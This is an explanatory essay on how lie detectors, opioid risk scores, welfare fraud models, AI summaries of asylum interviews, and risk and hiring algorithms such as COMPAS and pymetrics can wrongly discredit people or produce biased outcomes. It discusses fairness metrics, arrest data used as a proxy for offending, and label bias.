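Researchers have tested other lie detectors on videos, and the standard collection comes from real trials. It originally had 121 clips of witnesses and defendants whose statements police had verified as true or false. Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022), in *Can lies be faked?*, removed clips in which the speaker was hard to see, which left 110 clips of 51 people. Women were telling the truth in 35.3% of their clips and men in 78.6% of theirs. In numbers of clips, this comes to:

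| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 24 | 33 |
| Lying | 44 | 9 |

A program that labelled every woman as lying and every man as truthful would be right about 77 of the 110 clips, or 70%. That is better than several published classifiers, and much better than three people who judged the original clips without sound and averaged 46.5%. The program would also mislabel all 24 truthful women as lying and all 9 lying men as truthful.

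Camara and colleagues credit Mambreyan and colleagues with showing that a classifier can exploit this imbalance, and list accuracies of 64.6% for a version that used a gender classifier and 57.4% for one that used features of the speaker's movements. Other teams have reported accuracies above 90% on the same videos. Gender alone can't explain figures that high, but a classifier may also learn to recognise individuals. One person appears in 21 of the 110 clips. If a speaker's clips are in both the training and test sets, the classifier may get the answer right just by recognising the face.

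The imbalance comes from which trials happened to be included in the collection. In a second set of videos, from a television game in which celebrities describe a hidden object and may lie about it, women were truthful in 53.3% of clips and men in 39.6%. The rule that worked for the trials would be right only about 43% of the time on these clips. A company that tested its product only on the trial videos could easily mistake a prejudice about women for skill at detecting lies.

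### Travellers and job applicants

The European research project iBorderCtrl developed a system to screen travellers before they reached the border. A traveller answered questions on camera, such as whether her suitcase contained anything prohibited, and the software looked for signs of lying. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023), summarising an analysis by Sanchez and colleagues, reports that the software used 38 features, including blinks of the left eye and increased redness of the face. Its developers trained it on 32 actors who played honest or dishonest travellers, and reported that it recognised 73.66% of the lies and 75.55% of the truthful answers.

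A system with these rates would be close to useless at a border. If 10 in every 10,000 travellers were lying and the rates applied to whole interviews, it would flag about 7 of the liars and 2,443 honest people. Sanchez and colleagues doubted that it would work even this well, because so few actors had supplied the training data. Actors told to lie have nothing to fear from being caught, whereas honest travellers may be frightened of being turned back. Cameras may also detect blushing less reliably on dark skin, though Dinges and colleagues report no comparison of travellers by race.

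Dinges and colleagues mention a further problem, which also affects polygraphs. Honest people tend to think their innocence is obvious, and may react more aggressively than liars when they feel disbelieved. A guard or a program may then treat the anger as a sign of guilt. People who have often been disbelieved because of their race or class may be quicker to notice when it happens again. If so, the prejudice of earlier listeners would make them look less honest to the next one.

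Massachusetts law forbids employers to use lie detectors on job applicants, and defines them broadly enough to include devices that claim to assess a person's honesty. Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had broken this law by using video interviews from the firm HireVue. According to his complaint, software analysed applicants' recorded answers and facial expressions to judge qualities including integrity. In February 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead. The parties then settled, so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector or whether it worked.

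### How a verdict changes accusations

People usually hesitate to call someone a liar, partly because a false accusation is embarrassing and damaging. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk and colleagues (2024) tested whether a machine's verdict removes this reluctance. They trained a language model on short statements about people's weekend plans, some true and some invented, and it classified about two thirds correctly. They then asked more than 2,000 other people to judge such statements.

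Without the algorithm, participants seldom accused anyone. When they could ask for its prediction, only a minority did, but those people consistently relied on it. When it classified a statement as a lie, they were more willing to accuse than participants who had received the same prediction without asking. Those who asked had not been especially inclined to accuse people beforehand.

This matters for VeriPol because investigators chose whether to run it. The police regarded that choice as a safeguard, but the officers who choose to run it may also be the most likely to act on its result. The experiment did not examine whether people more readily accept a machine's judgement that someone is lying when that person belongs to a group they distrust. The stakes were also low, and an officer who has to face the complainant may be more careful than the participants were.

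### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act treats lie detectors used by police, migration or border authorities as high-risk rather than banning them outright. Annex III of the Act covers AI systems that these authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools", and also lists systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. Lawyers might argue about whether VeriPol resembled a polygraph, since it did not measure pulse, but it seems to fit the evidence category because it scored victims' statements. Martínez Garay considers VeriPol the only one of the three Spanish tools that clearly meets the Act's definition of AI.

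Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible biases, document how accurate the systems are and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools. This ban could cover software that reads a job applicant's face for signs of nervousness, but not a program that looks for lies in the wording of a written answer.

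## Scores and summaries that compete with a claimant's own account

A computer system can make an official doubt someone even if nobody designed it to detect lies. VeriPol estimated whether a report was true, which was what its users wanted to know. Other systems estimate how likely a patient is to die of an overdose, or summarize an asylum interview, but doctors and caseworkers may then treat the result as evidence about whether the person is honest.

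### Opioid risk scores

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, turns a patient's entries into scores that doctors and pharmacists see when they look her up. One, the Overdose Risk Score, estimates her risk of dying from an accidental overdose on a scale from 0 to 999. Counts of NarxCare's use range from "over 20 states" to 52 of the country's 54 prescription monitoring programmes, the figure in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*.

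In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell, after telling her that her chart contained very high risk scores. Pharmacies also turned her away. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, uses her case to argue that a score can wrong a patient as a speaker. Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs, but her word counted for less than the score. Maia Szalavitz, who reported the case for WIRED in 2021, wrote that a likely cause of the high scores was the opioids and sedatives that vets had prescribed for Kathryn's dogs in her name.

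Elizabeth Amirault had a similar experience at a hospital in Indiana in August 2022, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. While waiting for a scan before a hip replacement, she told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. She recalls him answering that her Narx Score, which she had never heard of, was too high for him to give her narcotics.

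Even a perfect estimate of overdose risk would not show whether a patient is telling the truth about her pain. Someone who takes high doses because she has a painful disease may be honest and still at risk of an overdose. Her score could be a good reason to discuss safer treatment with her, but a poor reason to disbelieve her. Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians said they refused to prescribe to new patients with worrying database profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. That rule is hardest on people with chronic pain, who often have only their own word as evidence. Doctors do have reason to be cautious, because the authorities can take legal action against those who overprescribe.

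Bamboo Health published a technical description of the score in September 2023. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score comes from a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that VeriPol used. Its inputs include the total opioid dose over one and two years, the number of very high-dose prescriptions, and the number of prescribing doctors and dispensing pharmacies. The company trained it on one Midwestern state's records, comparing more than 5,000 people whose autopsies confirmed an accidental overdose with 500,000 patients of similar age and gender who had not died this way.

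An autopsy result does not depend on whether anyone believed the patient, but the score's inputs are more of a problem. A patient without good insurance may see whichever doctor is available, and a patient with several illnesses may need several specialists. Both will have more prescribers than someone with one regular doctor, and the database does not record why.

The company reported a precision of 75%, meaning that 75% of the people the model flagged had died of an overdose. Its figures imply that the model found about 57% of the people who died. If the company tested the model on data with one death for every 100 survivors, as in the training data, the model wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the survivors. If only one patient in 1,000 dies of an overdose where doctors use the score, the same error rates would give a precision of about 23%.

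Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from its published inputs, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Their versions reached a precision of only 0.01 to 0.32, even with added information about patients and their neighbourhoods. But these versions predicted different outcomes from the original, namely treatment for opioid addiction in one dataset and diagnoses of opioid-related harm in the other. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore does not prove NarxCare's scores wrong. Bamboo Health may use undisclosed inputs or processing steps. Its reported results may also be inflated because information about who died leaked into the inputs.

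Earlier tests of the real score were small. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies, covering patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. In these studies, the score had some predictive value, about as much as simpler checklists of warning signs. Nobody had tested whether using it reduced overdoses or left more patients in pain. The company marketed the scores as a way of "raising awareness", but its user guides recommended particular actions for particular scores.

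McElfresh and colleagues also found no public comparison of the score's accuracy across groups of patients, so the evidence does not show whether it treats Black patients, women or poor people unfairly. There is reason to check, because the American health service for veterans found such differences in STORM, its own model of overdose and suicide risk. Using records on more than a million patients, STORM's developers found that it predicted less well for veterans who were older, female or not white.

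A patient can challenge a NarxCare score by explaining her prescriptions, if someone tells her about the score and is willing to listen. Kathryn could have said that some of the prescriptions in her file were for her dogs, had she known they were there. But neither she nor her doctor could have worked out how far her score would fall without them, because key parts of the model remain secret.

### Fraud scores for people on benefits

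A benefit claim is also testimony. The claimant states her income, her rent and who lives with her, and an official accepts this or demands proof. Many governments use risk models to choose whose statements to check. The models described here score only people who claim benefits.

Uneven checking alone can make poorer people look dishonest. If officials check many benefit claimants and few company directors, most of the false statements on file will come from claimants, even if the two groups are equally honest.

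The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, introduced a model that gave applications a risk score between 0 and 1. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. One input was Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show her the reasons for them.

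Parents found it very hard to answer because the tax authority often did not tell them what they had done wrong. It could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and some families lost their homes. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair that December, and the government resigned the following month.

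The model was only one cause. Investigators also investigated every customer of childcare agencies they suspected, and the courts long accepted that a family could have to repay the full amount over a small error. Removing nationality from the model would have spared some of these families an investigation, but the families it still selected would have faced the same repayment rule.

Statistics Netherlands found that authorities had taken more than 1,000 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020. Many of the families already had other difficulties, so this figure does not show how many removals the scandal caused. The agency later compared affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made such measures more likely.

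Class affected the selection as well. The newspaper Trouw reported in 2021 that the model gave higher scores to applicants with low incomes. The poorest parents receive the largest childcare benefits, so an agency that wants to recover the most money has a reason to look at them first. But the size of their benefits is not evidence that they are less truthful.

Rotterdam fed caseworkers' impressions of claimants directly into a welfare fraud model, which it used until 2021. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Its 315 inputs included caseworkers' opinions of a claimant's appearance and of how well she communicated. Being a woman, being a parent and speaking little Dutch could all raise a claimant's score. A caseworker who found a claimant evasive because she struggled with Dutch could therefore have made her more likely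 to be investigated by someone who had never met her.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is a loan for people who cannot wait for their first payment, so even a short delay can hurt. In December 2024, the Guardian reported on an internal analysis obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. In it, the department had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested for differences by race or sex.

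The department answered that a member of staff always makes the final decision. But by then, a claimant flagged by the model has already lost time and come under suspicion. The published version also hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, so a claimant could not use it to show that the model had treated her unfairly.

If a model selects one group more often than another, that alone does not prove it is biased, because errors may be more common in the first group. But according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, selection was often wrong for housing benefit. About two thirds of the claims that the department's system marked as high-risk over three years were correct, so some 200,000 people were investigated unnecessarily.

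France's national family benefits agency gives a monthly score to the households it pays and sends inspectors to some of those with high scores. In 2023, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained older versions of the code, in which a low income, unemployment, and a disability benefit combined with work all raised the score. The model looks for overpayments, most of which need not involve a lie. Someone whose hours change every month has to report more figures under more complicated rules than someone with a steady salary, and will make more mistakes. The higher score may therefore predict mistakes accurately, but it leads to a false judgement of sincerity if the inspector arrives expecting a cheat.

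The Swedish evidence comes closer to showing unfair errors. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to check parents who claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data on several thousand claimants, including whether an investigation had found anything wrong. The model had disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, and those with low incomes or no degree. It had also wrongly flagged people from these groups more often, so differences in how often claimants made mistakes on their claims cannot fully explain the pattern.

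Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined the Danish benefits agency's models. One is designed to identify people who falsely claim to live alone, partly by detecting unusual household arrangements. Another is designed to identify claimants with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. A family with several generations in one flat, or a couple who live apart for work, may look suspicious only because most Danes live differently. Amnesty did not get full access to the code and data, so it could criticise the models' criteria but not measure their error rates for each group.

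### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, introduced a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation for all its caseworkers in April 2026. It uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write a short summary of the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Another tool, introduced in July 2025, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Neither tool gives a verdict on the claimant's credibility.

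Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion* (2026), which the digital rights organisation commissioned from three barristers, explains that a caseworker must consider all the material facts to decide whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. The main evidence is often the claimant's own account, which caseworkers check for detail and consistency. A search tool would show the caseworker some of the claimant's original words, but a generative model writes new ones, as Johari (2026) stresses, and may lose or change details.

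A claimant might tell her interviewer that the police searched her house in March and came back in May to arrest her brother. If a model's summary mentions only a single raid in May, and she later refers to the search in March, she will seem to have changed her story, even though the summary introduced the inconsistency. If the summary leaves out her brother's arrest, her fear may seem exaggerated. A caseworker who already expects people from the claimant's country to lie has less reason to go back and check what she said.

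The Home Office tested the tool in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. A sample of their decisions was of similar quality, and none of the caseworkers interviewed thought that the summary had influenced them. But people often misjudge such influence; Glickman and Sharot's participants, for example, underestimated a biased algorithm's effect on them.

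The trial was also much safer than ordinary use because specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even then, 23% of those who answered a survey were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, though just 26 people responded.

Once the tool was in general use, specialists checked only 0.3% of its summaries from April to July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). That figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. Of the 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures do not explain the other 19. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that specialists reviewed 56 summaries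 that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 failed this second review. Those 30 are 15% of the whole sample.

Both rates are higher than the 9% in the trial, but the specialists may have applied a different standard. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the current standard, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting an overview of the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which includes whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. A reviewer might still judge a summary not useful because of a serious omission, but a fluent summary that leaves out one decisive event could pass.

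Ministers point out that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* reproduces the April 2026 answer to Parliament that sets out this rule. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes were saved on reading the transcript, so the summary must be replacing some of that reading. This doesn't quite follow, because a caseworker who knows the outline of a story can read all of it faster. But she may also read it less critically, looking for what the summary has led her to expect. The summaries in the trial version did not show where in the transcript each fact came from.

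The claimant is the person most likely to notice a mistake in an AI summary. She can correct the record of her interview, but the Home Office does not show her the summary or tell her that it has used AI. If a refusal misstates her account, she can dispute the decision but may never learn where the error began. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the Home Office also does not require caseworkers to check the tools' output against the source.

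Asylum decisions were often poor before the tool arrived. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, carried out between June and December 2025, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calculated that only 54% of the decisions sampled over the previous year were satisfactory. The Home Office's own figure was 62%. Inspectors found that some interviewers asked claimants to keep their answers short and did not properly explore important facts. Some staff had also broken the rules by using ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. A summary can't include facts that the interviewer never let the claimant give. An accurate summary might still help a hurried caseworker notice a fact she would otherwise have missed, so a fair test would compare decisions made with and without unchecked summaries, but nobody has published such a comparison.

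No one has shown that the summaries are worse for claimants of a particular race, gender or nationality. The trial found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it included too few people to test the others properly. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments of both tools, but Alsherif and Deen found that it had not published them. Its later checks are too few to show whether the summaries are worse for some groups. If 15% of summaries failed for speakers of one language and 30% for speakers of another, a comparison of 50 summaries from each group would miss the difference about half the time.

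## Biased predictions in courts, hospitals and hiring

The Home Office has published too few checks to show whether its asylum summaries are worse for some groups, but researchers have compared results across groups for several systems in courts, hospitals and hiring. These systems predict how risky a defendant is, how much care a patient needs or how well an applicant would do a job. Such predictions don't have to involve judging whether someone is telling the truth, since a defendant can get a high risk score even if everyone believes him. But the systems share a weakness with models that judge credibility, because the developers of both can't directly observe what their customers want to know and use something in the records instead.

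| Decision | What the user wants to know | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a defendant | Whether he will commit another crime | Whether police arrested him again |
| Whether to give a patient extra care | How ill she is | How much her care cost |
| Whether to shortlist an applicant | How well he would do the job | Whom employers hired in the past |

### COMPAS and its critics

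The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a reoffending score developed by the company Northpointe and used by some American courts. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the software gave them scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe called 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

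In 2016 journalists obtained two years of these scores and checked whether police had arrested each person for a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are its results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
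| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have had a medium or high risk score. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

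Northpointe replied that precision was about the same for both groups, so a medium or high score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, argued that the right test was calibration and that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the scores roughly met both standards.

Calibration and equal precision are easy to confuse. Suppose scores of 60% and 90% are both accurate for two groups, and a court flags anyone above 50%. If most flagged people in one group score 60% and most in the other score 90%, precision will differ even though the scores are calibrated.

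ProPublica answered that Northpointe had looked at the scores from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and precision helps her estimate that. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care how often people like him get a high score.

### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were measuring different things, and a short calculation shows why the results had to diverge. Let p be the base rate, v the precision and m the false negative rate. Reoffenders whom the system flags make up p(1 − m) of all defendants. For each of them, the system also flags (1 − v)/v people who will not reoffend. Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged share of all defendants, and dividing by 1 − p gives their share of the people who will not reoffend:

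false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Now take two groups of 1,000 defendants, with a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Will reoffend and flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Will not reoffend but flagged | 217 | 173 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

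The first group has more reoffenders than the second, so the system correctly flags more people in it. Because the same share of flags is correct in both groups, the system also wrongly flags more people in the first. That group has fewer people who will not reoffend, so a larger share of them is wrongly flagged.

A developer could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 29% and keep precision at 60%, but the system would then miss 57% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 35% of the other's. As Chouldechova points out, a system with equal precision for both groups can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the groups' base rates differ. The exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, but COMPAS classified only about 65% of the Broward defendants correctly.

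Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates remained with a stricter threshold for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly given that rating.

The gap matters most when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a judge adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a medium or high score. With the Broward error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants who would not have reoffended, even if the judge applied the rule identically to everyone. If the score instead brought help, such as a place in a drug treatment programme, the same false positives would do less harm.

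### Arrests as a biased record

All these figures depend on the base rates, which ProPublica miscalculated. It left out some people who had not reoffended because it had followed them for less than two years, but kept comparable people who had. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates. The main finding therefore still holds, but the published precision was too high. At the corrected base rate, the published error rates imply that about 52% of the people with medium or high scores were arrested again, not 61%.

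More seriously, the base rates count arrests, not crimes. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect whom the police arrest, and equal precision would then mean only that the score predicts arrests equally well for both groups.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute some researchers' argument that making risk scores fairer also makes them less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. They say this argument treats a biased record as the truth. They analysed the COMPAS data with methods meant to separate the effect of race from the effects of factors correlated with it, and concluded that the data was biased against Black defendants and that models like COMPAS made the bias worse. They also found that a fairness requirement need not make predictions of reoffending less accurate.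 But they acknowledge that reliable figures on who commits crimes don't exist, so their case depends on how far arrest records differ from actual offending, and in which direction.

The direction of racial disparities in arrest varies by crime. Police have a lot of discretion over drug and traffic offences, and ample evidence shows that minorities are more likely to be arrested for them. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within each state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery.

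Most of that difference arose because police made arrests less often in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or that Black residents, who have good reason to distrust the police, may cooperate less. If the first explanation is right, prejudice against Black victims means that some of their attackers are never arrested for those crimes, and a model trained on arrests will rate those attackers as safer than they are.

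Risk scores based on arrests can also depend on whether police believed a complainant, even if the developer never meant to measure belief. When an officer wrongly closes a woman's rape complaint as unfounded, the man she accused is not arrested, so in the data he looks like someone who has not reoffended. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such scores can severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

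### Illness measured by its cost

American hospitals use software to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and a nurse who coordinates their care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

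The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Patients with predicted costs in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, while those somewhat below that needed a doctor's recommendation.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, caring for a Black patient cost about $1,800 less a year. This is label bias, and an audit that checked the software only against costs would have missed it.

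Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get less treatment from them. Disbelief could also contribute. A doctor who thinks a patient is exaggerating her pain may not order a scan, which lowers the cost of her care and therefore her score. The study did not measure how much of the gap came from disbelief.

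To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then tested changing the label, a remedy that a developer could use. They trained three models on the same kinds of data and looked at who ranked in the top 3%.

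| What the model predicted | Share of Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The company that made the software repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758, without new patients or a more powerful model.

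The new label counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If doctors dismiss some Black patients' symptoms, those patients will have too few diagnoses on file, and even the corrected model will underrate their needs. The hospital had better evidence than most agencies would because it could also look at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, but these are missing for patients whose doctors never ordered the tests.

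### Learning from past hires

Employers want to know who would do a job well, but they can observe this only for the people they hire. A developer may therefore train a model to find applicants who resemble those hired before, and the model will then learn the preferences of whoever hired them.

In 2014, Amazon began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It was trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Jeffrey Dastin, Reuters, 2018), the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

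Amazon's engineers stopped the software from penalising those terms, but they couldn't be sure it would not use other proxies for gender. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. There is no evidence of how many women the tool harmed, if any.

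### Pymetrics and the problem with pooled data

Much better evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company let the researchers study its data but could not veto their findings.

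Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as attention, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics compared how at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role played with how random people from its database played. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Employers usually rejected these applicants without looking at them. The model therefore measured how closely an applicant's play resembled that of current staff, which may or may not show whether the applicant would be good at the job.

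American regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide whether a hiring method deserves investigation. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap between the groups is also too large to be likely due to chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, so the company passed, as its own researchers had reported earlier.

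Pooling can hide large disparities, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Second job | 40% | 60% | 1.50 |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

The combined figures pass the test even though each job fails it, one because it disadvantages Black applicants and the other because it disadvantages White applicants. A Black applicant rejected for the first job gains nothing from the second employer's preference for Black applicants.

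When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, 5.3% on Asian applicants and 0.5% on White applicants. Popular jobs were among those affected, so 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to a position with adverse impact on their group. If these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

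These figures already account for the positive results that hundreds of tests would produce by chance. They are probably too low, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the researchers left out positions with too few people to test. The games contained no names, photographs or CVs, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model. A model can pass a fairness check on the people used to build it and still fail on later applicants, but the study did not establish whether this was the cause.

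The study also could not measure how good the applicants were, so it doesn't show that the rejected people would have done the jobs well or that any employer broke the law. Under American law, adverse impact can start an investigation, and the employer may then defend the method as necessary for the job. The researchers did not see whom the employers finally hired. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) similarly distinguishes checking how a hiring tool behaves from checking the results of the whole hiring process.

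### Rejection by every employer

When several employers use the same vendor's software, one poor result can hurt a person's applications to all of them. One vendor assessed applicants with games they could play only once every 330 days, so a poor performance could count against them for most of a year. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. An average position turned down 41.8% of applicants, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been turned down for all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were turned down for all ten.

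Bommasani and colleagues attribute the clustering of rejections in the pymetrics data to reliance on a single vendor. They compare their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were no more clustered than chance would predict. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally attractive. Some real applicants may be weaker candidates for almost any job, which could explain part of the pymetrics clustering.

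In a simulation, the researchers ran the games of 939 applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models, which suggests that these people were not simply unemployable. But an applicant would have needed to try about 25 related positions to be 99.9% sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A shared model can therefore work like the systematic prejudice that Fricker describes, though only within the job market, and it can affect people who don't belong to any disadvantaged group.

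### Names on CVs

Employers increasingly use language models to sort CVs. Researchers test these models with identity-swap tests, which change only the name on a CV. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers. A CV ranks higher the closer its numbers are to those of the job description. They put 120 names on more than 500 real CVs and compared these CVs with job descriptions in nine occupations.

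The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of cases and names associated with women in only 11.1%. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's. Each case is a statistical comparison of two groups, so the first figure does not mean that 85.1% of White applicants would beat an equally qualified Black rival. The models could have favoured White names consistently but only slightly.

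Newer studies have found different patterns. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five chatbot models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher than similar men, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

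Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found racial bias in the other direction. When prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Without those details, simple instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work.

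The results may be compatible, because Wilson and Caliskan's models measured how similar two texts were, whereas the later studies tested chatbots' judgements, and most chatbots have had alignment training. Given these differences, an employer can't assume a published result applies to its own model and prompt. All three studies used systems that are now at least a year old, and none observed real hiring decisions.

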